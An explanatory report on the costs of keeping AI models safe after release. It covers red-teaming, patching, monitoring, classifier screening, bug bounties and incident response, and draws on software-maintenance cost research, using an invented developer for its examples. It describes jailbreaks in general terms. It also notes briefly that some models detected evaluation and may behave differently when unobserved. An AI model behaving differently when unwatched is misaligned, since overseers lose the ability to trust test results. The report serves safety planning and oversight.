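# Who pays for safety maintenance after an AI model ships

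## What safety maintenance is and who could pay for it

Safety maintenance is the work that keeps an AI model from causing harm after its release. It consists of testing the model for new faults, patching them, monitoring how people use the model, and responding when something goes wrong. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, does much of this work. Deployers, the businesses that build the model into their own products or operations, do some of it. The work costs money for as long as anyone uses the model, but the income from the model does not always last that long. Who pays depends partly on how the developer sells the model and partly on who is harmed when nobody funds the work.

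### Why a released model needs upkeep

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version. But the way people use the model keeps changing. New users make requests that no tester thought of, attackers share tricks and improve on them, and deployers connect the model to browsers, email accounts and databases. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that connecting an AI system to a tool as ordinary as a calculator may change its performance. Some situations, such as two AI systems interacting, are very hard to anticipate.

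New connections can also make an old fault more dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training should prevent. In a chatbot without tools, a jailbreak may produce nothing worse than forbidden text. Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that in an agent with access to files and accounts, the same jailbreak can become a command to send, write or execute something. So a weakness that a developer reasonably judged minor at release can become serious a year later without any change to the model's weights.

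Harder testing before release would reveal only some of this to the developer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives three reasons. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not.

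### The four tasks

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that someone can fix the faults. A tester might spend a week posing as a customer of a bank whose chatbot runs on the model, rephrasing a request until the chatbot reveals another customer's balance. Developers also do this before release, but each change to a model's defences gives testers something new to attack. According to its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its safety classifiers (separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones) through large-scale human red-teaming, then tested newer versions again. The company also runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a way past its defences.

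Patching means correcting a fault once someone has found it. In November 2026, TechRadar reported in *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT after outside researchers got past one of its protective settings. A patch often leaves the model's weights unchanged, and only some incidents call for retraining. Natanzi and Tang list other places where a fix may go, including the standing instructions in the prompt, the filters on retrieved documents, the system's stored memories and its permissions to use tools.

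How quickly a patch can be released depends on its type. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a set of language-model filters with two kinds of update. Signatures, which are fixed patterns the filter matches, can go out quickly. Machine-learning detectors take longer because a retrained detector may start blocking harmless requests and disrupt a customer's business. Security vendors have made this mistake before, releasing updates that caused large numbers of false alarms and broke critical systems.

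For that reason, a careful patch creates further work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, recommends keeping a collection of past failures and testing every update against it. The new version then goes out in stages. It may first run in the background on live traffic, where it cannot affect anyone, and then serve a small share of users, with an automatic return to the old version if results get worse. Each incident adds another test to the collection, so the amount of checking tends to grow as the model ages. Checking also delays useful updates, so the survey reserves the strictest checks for tools that can do serious damage.

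Monitoring means watching how a released model behaves and how people use it. Stein and Dunlop report that some companies scan conversations to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how well it serves its users, whether it withstands attack, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

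Safety maintenance requires information that no single party holds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides this information into three kinds: which businesses have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. A developer may know which businesses send requests to its model without knowing what they do with the answers. A person who is harmed may not know that a model was involved.

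Incident response means finding, containing, correcting and reporting a harmful failure in a deployed model. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a hostile group uses a model to help with a cyberattack. The developer first contacts the government's cybersecurity agency and other companies in the industry. It blocks the attackers if it can identify them. Otherwise, it may admit only users it has already vetted, limit how often anyone can query the model, or switch off the capabilities the attackers rely on. Shutting the model down is the last resort. Once the attack is over, staff fix the underlying fault and check that the model works properly again.

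The article draws on a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. The framework has four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover. To prepare, staff work out before an incident what could go wrong, choose the warning signs that will trigger a response, and decide who has the authority to act. A developer that takes preparation seriously therefore pays for incident response even in a year without incidents.

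### Who could pay

The developer is the obvious payer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a standing team of specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering who work on a model throughout its life. A company funds such a team from revenue or investors' money and recovers what it can through its prices.

A cloud host, the company whose data centres run the model, could also pay. Hosts can see which businesses use which models and can cut off access. Competition and privacy concerns make hosts reluctant to share what they see, according to Stein and Dunlop.

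Deployers already provide much of the safety maintenance, mostly as staff time. Anthropic suggests in its *API safeguards tools* guidance that business customers require their users to open accounts, suspend those who repeatedly break the rules, restrict users to a limited set of prompts where possible, and add safety filters.

In 2026, Anthropic gave business customers the option of taking over one monitoring task. In June it had begun requiring that traffic on its strongest models be stored for 30 days, to help it defend against misuse. Business customers objected, wanting more control over their data, and on September 1 the company announced an alternative, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The logs can now stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems still flag suspicious activity, but the flags go to the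 customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Help Net Security, in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, told security staff at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff."

End users pay through subscription prices, and they also do unpaid work when they check answers and report faults. Rao and colleagues collected open questions from practitioners, including how to lighten that burden.

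An insurer pays after a loss, using premiums collected from developers or deployers. Insurance therefore spreads the cost among the companies that buy it, which still provide most of the money.

Taxpayers fund some of the groundwork. For example, government staff ran workshops with about 200 outside experts for the report by Rao and colleagues, which anyone can read for free. Stein and Dunlop want governments to fund more research on AI systems in use, and cite the grants of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) as a model.

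The remaining payer is the third party, who never agreed to pay. A third party is someone whom a model harms and who has no contract with its developer or deployer, such as a job applicant whom a screening system rejects because of her name. If missing maintenance led to the rejection and nobody compensates her, she bears the loss of the job.

Economists call a loss like this an externality because it falls on people other than the one who decides. A developer that considers only its own costs will ignore the applicant's loss when it chooses how much testing to do.

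Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A deployer fully insured against its chatbot's mistakes, for instance, has less reason to pay someone to read the chatbot's logs.

With so many possible payers, a task can also end up with none. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' accounts, lists organisational and skill gaps, including fragmented ownership and unclear accountability, among the most frequently reported obstacles to monitoring. The review covers machine learning in general, where one company often runs the whole system. Responsibility is unlikely to be any clearer when a developer, a host and a deployer share the work. Rao and colleagues list "Who Monitors?" among the open questions.

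### Three ways of selling a model

A developer that sells a one-off licence for a model receives the revenue first and pays for upkeep later. Open weights also need upkeep after release, but they may never bring in revenue. This gap between revenue and upkeep applies much less to metered access, a large part of the business, because customers pay as they use the model.

Under metered access, the model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud host controls, and customers pay by usage. The developer therefore receives revenue during the same months it has to pay for upkeep. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers on consumption-based fees. Central control also lets the developer protect every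 customer with a single patch.

But the revenue continues only while customers stay. Herrera and Kahn found that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called the income "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic has tried to make it more secure by offering lower rates to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Even with these commitments, usage affects when the company can record the revenue, as EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

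Another difficulty is that upkeep does not shrink in proportion to use. Suppose that nine in ten customers move to a newer model and the rest use the old one as much as before. Fees from the old model fall by about nine-tenths, but the red team still has the same model to attack, and a single malicious remaining user can do as much damage as before. Metered access brings in income for as long as the model is used, but that income may not cover the upkeep, and at some point the developer may prefer to switch the old model off.

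Under a one-off licence, the customer pays upfront for a copy of the model to run on its own machines, perhaps for years. A hospital that cannot let patient records leave the building might want these terms. This arrangement is more familiar from older software than from the leading AI models. If researchers discover a new attack in the fourth year, fixing the model brings the developer no new income unless the customer has also bought a maintenance contract. The developer could fund the work from the first year's income if it had set some aside. It also depends on the customer to install each patch, and often to notice problems, because the customer holds the logs.

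The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download for free. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that China has embraced such models. The developer may earn money by hosting the same model or selling something else, but people who run their own copies need not pay it anything. The developer also cannot recall or update those copies. Blocking users, limiting requests and shutting the model down all require control over access, and Tech Policy Press describes a developer's ability to use such tools on open models as minimal or non-existent.

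The upkeep then falls to whoever runs the copy. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) considers organisations that take an open model after someone has retrained it for a special purpose. This retraining can weaken the original model's safety behaviour. The organisation often cannot repeat the full safety training, because that would take too much computing power, delay the release too long, or require unpublished details of the retraining. It must then patch the copy as best it can and decide whether to release it.

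Some people who run copies of a model will not want its safeguards. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects that today's strongest models will be trivial to jailbreak by 2035, while some of their capabilities, above all in biology, will be as deadly as they are now. The forecast extrapolates from how easily old models can be jailbroken today. It is probably too pessimistic for a model that the developer still hosts, since the developer can put a newer safety classifier in front of the old weights or withdraw the model. But someone with a downloaded copy can leave the classifier out.

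## What the evidence on software maintenance costs shows

Companies have paid for software maintenance for decades, so software is the obvious place to look when estimating what upkeep of an AI model might cost. The usual claim is that maintenance accounts for 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost. O'Reilly's *The 60/60 Rule* gives an average of 60 percent, with a range of 40 to 80. Minkiewicz, in *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, puts the general belief at 65 to 85 percent of the cost of owning a program, and adds that very few studies exist. The two most cited surveys measured how staff spent their time rather than lifetime cost.

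### Two surveys from the 1970s

Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins sent a questionnaire to 120 organisations and published the results in 1978. Sixty-nine organisations replied. The questionnaire ran to 35 pages, and maintenance managers filled it in by estimating how their departments divided their time. On average, 48.0 percent of working hours went to maintaining and enhancing existing programs and 46.1 percent to new development, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies' Maintenance of Computer Programs* (1981). (GAO is the audit office of the US Congress.)

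The survey divided maintenance into three categories that software engineers still use. Corrective maintenance fixes faults, such as a payroll program that prints the wrong total. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its surroundings change, for instance when the company buys a new operating system. Perfective maintenance improves a program that already works, mostly by adding features users ask for. The managers classified 17.4 percent of maintenance effort as corrective, 18.2 percent as adaptive and 60.3 percent as perfective.

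Lientz and Swanson began a larger survey in late 1977 and received answers from 487 organisations. Staff again spent about half their time on maintenance. Later writers have often mixed up the two surveys. Jim Bird found several conflicting versions of the results and went back to the 1980 book, as he recounts in DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. In the larger survey, maintenance work was 21.7 percent corrective, 23.6 percent adaptive and 51.3 percent perfective. Customers' requests for enhancements alone took 41.8 percent.

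In both surveys, more than half of maintenance work went into improving programs that already worked. Safety maintenance of an AI model is more like the corrective and adaptive work, which made up 45 percent of maintenance in the larger survey, or a little under a quarter of all staff time.

The managers' estimates may not be very accurate. In the 1978 survey, 49.3 percent of respondents said their answer on this point was based on reasonably accurate data, 37.7 percent said minimal data and 8.7 percent said none. In *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003) doubt that even the first group had good data. They examined the changes to three products: a commercial real-time program, the core of the Linux operating system, and GCC, a set of compilers. Between 53 and 57 percent of the changes were corrective, about three times the survey's figure.

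That result is a count of changes, though, while the survey was about time. Correcting one line of a comment can count as much as rewriting a large module. Schach and colleagues argue that converting their counts to effort would widen the gap, because other researchers found that a repair takes about 1.8 times as much work as an improvement of similar size. But that argument holds only if the repairs and improvements in their data were of similar size, and new features may well be bigger.

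The type of software probably explains more. Kemerer and Slaughter (1997), in *Determinants of Software Maintenance Profiles*, also counted changes, but in a merchandising company's business systems. Of 5,488 changes, 83 percent were enhancements and only 12 percent were repairs. A company's order system has to change with every new sales policy, while the core of an operating system gets fewer user requests for additions such as new reports. The 1978 survey also covered business software, so its low figure for repairs is plausible for such software.

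### Percentages of different totals

*Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) lists the commonly quoted figures and what each one measures. *A longitudinal study of development and maintenance* (Davidsen and Krogstie, 2010) compares repeated surveys in the United States and Norway. GAO (2025) gives a recent figure for the US government. The shares range from 40 to over 90 percent, but they are shares of different things.

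| Maintenance share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Total software costs (1979) | Koskinen |
| Over 50% | Staff time in 487 organisations (1981) | Koskinen |
| 65–75% | Available software engineering effort (1984) | Koskinen |
| 60–70% | Operating budgets for information systems (1988 and 1990) | Koskinen |
| 75% | Information system budgets of Fortune 1000 companies (1993) | Koskinen |
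| Over 90% | Total software costs (1990 and 2000) | Koskinen |
| About 40% | Overall working time, US and Norwegian surveys (1970s to 1990s) | Davidsen and Krogstie |
| About 80% | Yearly federal spending on IT, including operations (2025) | GAO |

Maintenance's share of one year's budget can be a poor guide to a program's lifetime cost. Suppose a company builds one system a year for $1 million, spends $200,000 a year maintaining each, and retires each after ten years. Once it has ten systems running, it spends $1 million a year on building and $2 million on maintenance, so maintenance takes 67 percent of the budget. If the company then halves its spending on new systems, maintenance's share rises to 80 percent, although no system has become more expensive to maintain.

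Estimates also depend on what counts as maintenance. At 15 federal computer sites GAO visited for the 1981 report, programmers spent 66 percent of their time on maintenance. In questionnaires from about 350 other sites, the average was 53 percent. GAO suspected that some of those sites had left out changes requested by users because they regarded them as development. None of the 15 sites had an accounting system that recorded maintenance costs. Other totals include telephone support. GAO's *Software Operations and Maintenance* notes that help desks and perfective work (improvements rather than fixes) often make up most of the effort after delivery.

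### How long systems last

Maintenance can make up most of a program's lifetime cost only if the program stays in use long enough. Suppose a program costs $1 million to build and 20 percent of that, $200,000, to maintain each year. If the company retires it after two years, maintenance has cost $400,000, or 29 percent of the total. After five years maintenance has cost as much as building the program, and after ten it has cost $2 million, or 67 percent of the total. At this rate the program has to stay in use for seven and a half years for maintenance to reach 60 percent of lifetime cost, and twenty years for it to reach 80 percent.

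Derek Jones, who collects data on software engineering, argues that most programs do not last that long. In *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), he estimated that the average IBM application costs 0.81 times as much to maintain as to develop, which would put maintenance at about 45 percent of the total cost.

Jones combined two sets of data, which he had described earlier in *Break even ratios for development investment decisions* (2012). One came from a doctoral thesis and gave the hours spent developing 158 IBM systems and maintaining them for their first five years. On average, the five years of maintenance took about as many hours as development, so each year took roughly 20 percent of the development hours. The other came from a 1991 questionnaire to Japanese companies with mainframes, and gave the lifetimes of 95 systems. Jones fitted a curve in which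 88 percent of systems survive each year, so that half are gone after 5.4 years. He warned that small changes to the fit change this half-life considerably, and said only that it is probably between four and eight years.

Retiring programs early lowers the average and helps explain why people believe the higher figures. Suppose a company builds ten programs on the terms above, at $1 million each. Six last two years, three last five years and one lasts ten. The company spends $10 million building them and $7.4 million maintaining them, a maintenance-to-build ratio of 0.74.

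If it starts another ten like these every year, it will have 37 programs running at any moment, ten of them long-lived. The long-lived programs will make up more than a quarter of those in use, though they are only a tenth of those built. Anyone who surveys only the running programs will find that they cost, on average, 1.08 times as much to maintain over their lives as to build. Jones estimated that about 79 percent of the applications under maintenance at any moment have a maintenance-to-build cost ratio above one, and 68 percent have a ratio above two.

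On a mailing list, another engineer objected that some mainframe systems are still in critical use after several decades. Jones (2018) answered in *Development vs maintenance* that people notice long-lived software, but far more software dies young. He knew of only one dataset that measured this.

His average of 0.81 is less secure than the point about survival. For a constant yearly upkeep, the formula in his 2012 post gives the expected ratio over a program's life as

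m × s / (1 − s)

where m is yearly upkeep as a share of development cost and s is the share of systems that survive each year. With m at 0.20 and s at 0.88, the ratio is about 1.5, which would put maintenance at 60 percent of lifetime cost. The gap may come from the way Jones averaged. He used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low ratios. For the ten programs above, the harmonic mean is 0.54, although the company really spends 74 cents on upkeep for each dollar of building. Someone who has to fund the work needs the second number.

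Jones himself said the weak point was the assumption that yearly upkeep stays constant. The true ratio is lower if upkeep falls as a program ages, and lower still if one counts projects that companies cancel before release. One reader of his post suggested counting rewrites as maintenance of the original program, which would raise the ratio. Davidsen and Krogstie similarly point out that many "new" systems mostly replace old ones without letting users do much more. They use a separate measure, application portfolio upkeep, which counts such replacements together with repairs and adaptation.

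Respondents to GAO's 1981 questionnaire said that programs in COBOL, the main business language of the time, lasted 5.4 years on average. As a rough estimate, upkeep at 20 percent of the building cost per year would total slightly more than the building cost over that period. Altogether, the evidence fits a maintenance share of about half of lifetime cost better than it fits 80 percent, though the share varies widely between programs. A company can also raise this share by leaving more of the testing and fixing until after release.

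Newer software may have shorter lives. In *Source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020), Jones wrote that most source code lasts only a few years. He had earlier analysed 134 services that Google had shut down and found a half-life of about 4.1 years, compared with about seven years for the mainframe systems using the same fitting method. But his analysis left out services still running, so it probably understates how long Google's services last.

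AI is changing the cost of both building and maintaining software. Jones writes in *Coding agents as developer tool or tool front end?* (2026) that coding agents have removed the cost hurdle to writing new code. Cheaper building would raise the ratio of maintenance costs to building costs even if maintenance costs stayed the same. Maintenance may also get cheaper, though not evenly. Jones describes a recent test in which three coding agents did not perform very well, compared with a specialised tool, at updating Linux device drivers after changes elsewhere in the system.

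### Why programs need changing and which ones break

Software does not wear out, but working programs can still need upkeep. Manny Lehman, who studied the development of a large operating system at IBM from 1968, gave the standard explanation. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) summarises his 1980 paper. Some programs solve an exactly stated problem, such as finding a square root, and a correct program of this kind stays correct. Lehman called programs that take part in human activity E-programs. An airline's booking system, for example, needs upkeep because its users, the law and the airline's competitors keep changing, and because the system itself changes how people buy tickets.

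From this Lehman and his colleagues derived what they called laws of software evolution, eventually eight of them. Godfrey and German, in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws*, restate them in plain words. Three bear directly on cost:

- Continuing change: users become less satisfied with a system unless someone keeps adapting it.
- Increasing complexity: a system grows more complex unless someone works to simplify it.
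- Declining quality: users see a system as getting worse unless someone carefully maintains it and adapts it to new conditions.

Together these laws mean that each change tends to make the next one harder, so a company that skips simplification will probably have higher maintenance costs later. Other laws describe how software grows, for example that each release involves about the same amount of work. Later studies cast doubt on several of these, especially for open-source software, whose developers release new versions when they see fit. Critics have also complained that the laws lack a solid basis in data. Lehman and his co-authors replied that they meant "law" in the looser sense used in the social sciences. The laws explain why upkeep continues, but they do not predict how much it will cost.

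Kemerer and Slaughter looked for something managers could use to plan. They studied 621 modules (separate programs within a larger system) from five business systems, including accounts receivable, shipping and telephone sales. The company's programmers had logged each change since installation. Two people classified every log entry as an enhancement, a repair or preventive work, and the researchers then used regression to see which module features were associated with more repairs.

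Modules needed more repairs if they were larger, were older or had a higher density of decisions, meaning that the code branched more often, as in "if the customer is overdue, do this, otherwise do that". Every 1,000 lines of code was associated with roughly one extra repair over a module's life, and every ten years of age with a little under one. Code with many branches is harder to follow and to test. Managers' views of how important a system was to the business predicted enhancements but had no clear link with repairs. All the factors together explained about 31 percent of the variation in repairs.

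Modules written by a code generator needed fewer repairs than hand-written ones of similar size, age and complexity. Kemerer and Slaughter thought it unlikely that programmers had just avoided touching the generated code, because the maintenance group had to keep each system running more than 99 percent of the time. However, staff told them that most maintenance went to hand-written additions stored outside the generator, so some of the repairs may have moved there instead of disappearing.

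Also, 17 percent of the modules received 80 percent of the repairs, so a manager could assign the best programmers to those modules or have the modules rewritten.

### What carries over to AI models

Lehman's account of changing surroundings fits AI models well. A language model that answers customers' questions is part of a human activity, just as a booking system is. Its developer also has to keep up with attackers. Most business software of the 1970s had no such opponents, so the old surveys cover little of this work. The mix of maintenance tasks for a model under attack may be closer to that of the Linux core, where repairs dominated, than to that of a payroll system.

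Regression testing, or rerunning old tests after each change, also applies to AI models. Schneidewind (1987), in *The State of Software Maintenance*, recommends it for ordinary software because changing one part of a program can disrupt another. In 1981, GAO found that testing maintenance changes took about 13 percent of computer time at the sites it studied. The problem is worse for AI models because programmers can often limit tests to the parts of a program that a change could affect, while retraining a model may alter its behaviour on almost any request.

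Old versions create work for both software companies and AI developers. When some customers stay on last year's release, the supplier has to test and patch both releases, and software companies sometimes charge extra for doing so. An AI developer that hosts its models can avoid some of this work by putting the same safety classifier in front of several versions, though it still has to check that the classifier works with each.

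Finding faults in an AI model is very different from finding them in conventional software. A programmer who finds the wrong line in a payroll program can correct it and see why the total was wrong. A developer whose model is jailbroken usually cannot identify the weights responsible. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, then test whether the attack still works, but a slightly reworded attack may succeed. A manager also cannot follow Kemerer and Slaughter's suggestion to assign the best staff to the most fault-prone sixth of the code.

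AI models also tend to have short lives. If a developer replaces a model after two years, upkeep at the example's rate of 20 percent a year would total only 40 percent of the cost of building it. But that rate comes from IBM software, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate for a model. It is also unclear what counts as upkeep. If a developer fixes a weakness only in the next model, part of the cost of training that model is upkeep of the old one, much as Davidsen and Krogstie count replacement systems.

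The biggest budget difference from ordinary software maintenance is that some AI safety measures cost money every time someone uses the model. A corrected payroll program costs about the same to run as the faulty one, but a safety classifier has to process each request or answer it screens. If two models cost the same to train and one handles ten times as many requests, its classifier will cost roughly ten times as much to run. Budgeting a fixed percentage of the training cost for the classifier would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of them.

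## The running costs of keeping a released model safe

Screening is only one cost of keeping a released model safe, and some of the others stay about the same whether the model has ten customers or ten thousand.

Larkfield, an invented developer, earns $1 billion a year from one model. It spends $400 million a year serving the model, which is the computing needed to answer customers' requests, and another $40 million, or 4 percent of revenue, on safety maintenance.

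| Larkfield's upkeep | Cost per year | Grows with use? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | $20m | Yes |
| Human review and threat investigation | $10m | Yes |
| Red-teaming and bug bounties | $6m | No |
| Patching and regression tests | $4m | No |

The amounts are illustrative and do not come from any developer's accounts. They cover one version of the model in a year without a serious incident.

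### Screening every request

Larkfield's $20 million for screening is 5 percent of its serving cost. Real developers have reported both higher and lower figures.

In early 2025, Anthropic published measurements of a system it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden content, a language model turns the list into a large set of example requests and answers, and engineers train two safety classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

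At that rate, screening would cost Larkfield about $95 million a year instead of $20 million, and its upkeep would take 11.5 percent of revenue.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a much cheaper successor. A light check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Part of the light check uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs little extra computing. Anthropic put the added computing at about 1 percent and wrongful refusals at 0.05 percent of harmless traffic. Larkfield would pay about $4 million a year for screening at this rate.

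The saving depends on most requests being harmless. If attackers flood the model with suspicious requests, the expensive classifier runs more often. Anthropic also built both systems mainly to block help with weapons of mass destruction, so a developer that also wants to screen for fraud or self-harm will probably pay more.

The overhead also depends on how large the classifier is relative to the model it protects. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, lists the company's prices in late 2026. Fable 5.1, a model for demanding work, costs $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of input and $50 per million of output. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output therefore costs 3.5 cents on Fable. Having Sonnet read the whole exchange as a safety check would add 0.3 cents, or about 9 percent. If Sonnet answered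 the request itself, the cost would be 0.7 cents and the same check would add 43 percent. These are prices rather than the developer's own costs, but they show why a cheap model needs a very small classifier.

Wrongful refusals also cost money, although they never appear as an expense. If Larkfield's revenue is spread evenly over its requests, refusing an extra 0.38 percent of them affects $3.8 million of business a year, and refusing 0.05 percent affects $0.5 million. The loss could be smaller, because users can rephrase their requests, or larger if a hospital stops using the model after it refuses several ordinary questions about drug doses.

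### Human review and threat investigation

A classifier can block a request in a fraction of a second, but someone may still have to find out who sent it and decide whether to close the account. This work grows with use because more traffic produces more alerts.

People can read only a small part of what a popular model produces. If Larkfield earns 2 cents per request, it must handle 50 billion requests a year to earn its revenue. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.05 percent of them would produce 25 million false alarms. If each takes five minutes to read and staff cost $60 an hour, reading them all would cost $125 million. Larkfield's entire review budget would cover 2 million of them, or 8 percent, and leave nothing for investigating real attacks.

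So developers need software to sort the alerts first. Microsoft's AI red team has found that language models can judge simple matters such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about weapons. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had to bring in specialists for answers that neither its own staff nor a model could assess. Automation therefore removes the cases that are cheapest to review, which raises the average cost of those left for people.

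The cost of threat investigation follows usage less closely than the cost of routine review. One group of state-backed hackers may occupy several investigators for weeks while sending very few requests, and a developer needs some investigators available even when traffic is low. Treating all $10 million of Larkfield's review budget as proportional to use therefore makes a little-used model look somewhat cheaper to maintain than it would be. Deployers also bear some of the cost, for example when business customers keep their own logs and read the alerts themselves.

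Acting on what reviewers find can cost more than the review. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Revenue for the period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth but did not predict how much of this revenue it would lose. Some of these customers may comply and stay.

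The same share of Larkfield's revenue would be $50 million to $70 million. Closing all those accounts would save $20 million to $28 million in serving costs but leave the company $30 million to $42 million worse off overall, which is about as much as it spends on all its safety maintenance.

### Red-teaming and bug bounties

The cost of red-teaming depends more on what a model can do and where businesses use it than on how many people use it. Microsoft's red team found that larger models understand more kinds of input, so testers have more to try, while some tests would be a waste of time on a small model. The same model poses far greater risks summarising patients' records than helping someone write fiction. Larkfield's $6 million is therefore fixed only while the model gains no new abilities or uses.

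Microsoft's team ran more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. As the number of products grew, testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates test prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. Automation also lets testers send the same prompt many times, which is necessary because the answers vary. To test one image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

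Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that safety testing still needs people to decide which risks matter, notice kinds of harm that no existing test covers, and judge how an answer would come across in another culture or to a person in distress. Testers also read a lot of disturbing material. Employers should let them step away when they need to and provide mental health support, which adds to the cost of each tester.

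A bug bounty lets a developer pay for results instead of hours. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden topics. That August, OpenAI offered the same amount to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous biology questions with a single jailbreak. OpenAI had raised its maximum payment for ordinary security faults, such as a way into other users' accounts, from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Larkfield's red-teaming budget would cover 240 bounties of $25,000, but would then have no money left to pay people to check the reports.

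Bounties can buy a lot of testing cheaply. Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge against its classifiers in February 2025 and estimated that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The company paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing, because most participants won nothing. That rate is a poor guide to the cost of a permanent team, because participants could choose a challenge they enjoyed and stop at any time, while a developer needs people who will also test the dull parts of the system.

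Red-teaming is never finished. Earlier research found that if a model has any chance of giving a particular answer, a long enough prompt can elicit it. Microsoft's team therefore aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. At the time of its report, jailbreaking most models was cheap.

### Patching and testing the patch

Red teams find faults, but other teams usually have to fix them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams receive the resources for repairs. A company that cuts its repair budget may therefore keep paying testers to find faults that nobody has time to fix.

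Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of a "break-fix cycle," in which testers attacked the models and developers corrected the weaknesses they found. Because repairs can introduce new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous testing and repair may work better than a single round. If each round costs Larkfield $1 million for testing and $600,000 for repairs, its combined $10 million pays for about six rounds a year.

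Some repairs are ordinary software maintenance and don't require changing the model. In one Microsoft operation, testers found a weakness in an outdated video component of an AI application. The service's developers installed a newer version and isolated the component from the network.

Changing how a model itself behaves can also be cheap, at least in a small experiment. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested a patch made of learned numbers that software adds to the start of every request, taking up as much room as 50 tokens. The model's weights stay the same. The researchers trained the patch first to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it prefer those answers over the original model's unsafe ones.

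In one experiment, training a patch for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters took 1.70 hours, compared with 2.32 hours for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. The patch reduced the toxicity of the model's answers by 69 percent, and LoRA by 73 percent. These hours do not include finding the fault or checking the repair, and the patch method requires a safer model to copy. Leading models are also far larger than the one in the experiment.

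The patch added 2.5 percent to the work of running the model, and LoRA added 24 percent. If Larkfield's patch added 2.5 percent to its serving cost, that would be $10 million a year, more than twice the company's entire patching budget. A repair that takes less than two hours to train can therefore become one of the larger costs of upkeep if it runs on every request. The patch's percentage should be smaller on long requests, because the patch stays the same length. A developer that uses LoRA can usually merge the new weights into the model, which removes most of the overhead.

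Patching could also save on distribution. The patch was 4.71 megabytes, while the model was about 13 gigabytes. Sending the patch to 1,000 customers who run their own copies would take less than 5 gigabytes of data transfer in total, compared with about 13,000 gigabytes for the whole model. A customer with a slow connection might install the patch but put off downloading a whole model.

The experiment also shows why a developer has to rerun old tests. Arif and colleagues gave the model 120 prompts, generated 25 answers to each, and counted how many prompts produced at least one toxic answer. Without a patch, all of them did. A patch against toxicity reduced this to 43 percent. The researchers then trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, using examples from the toxicity problem for half of this training. Gender bias almost disappeared, but the share of prompts with a toxic answer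 rose to 58 percent, which a developer testing only for gender bias would have missed.

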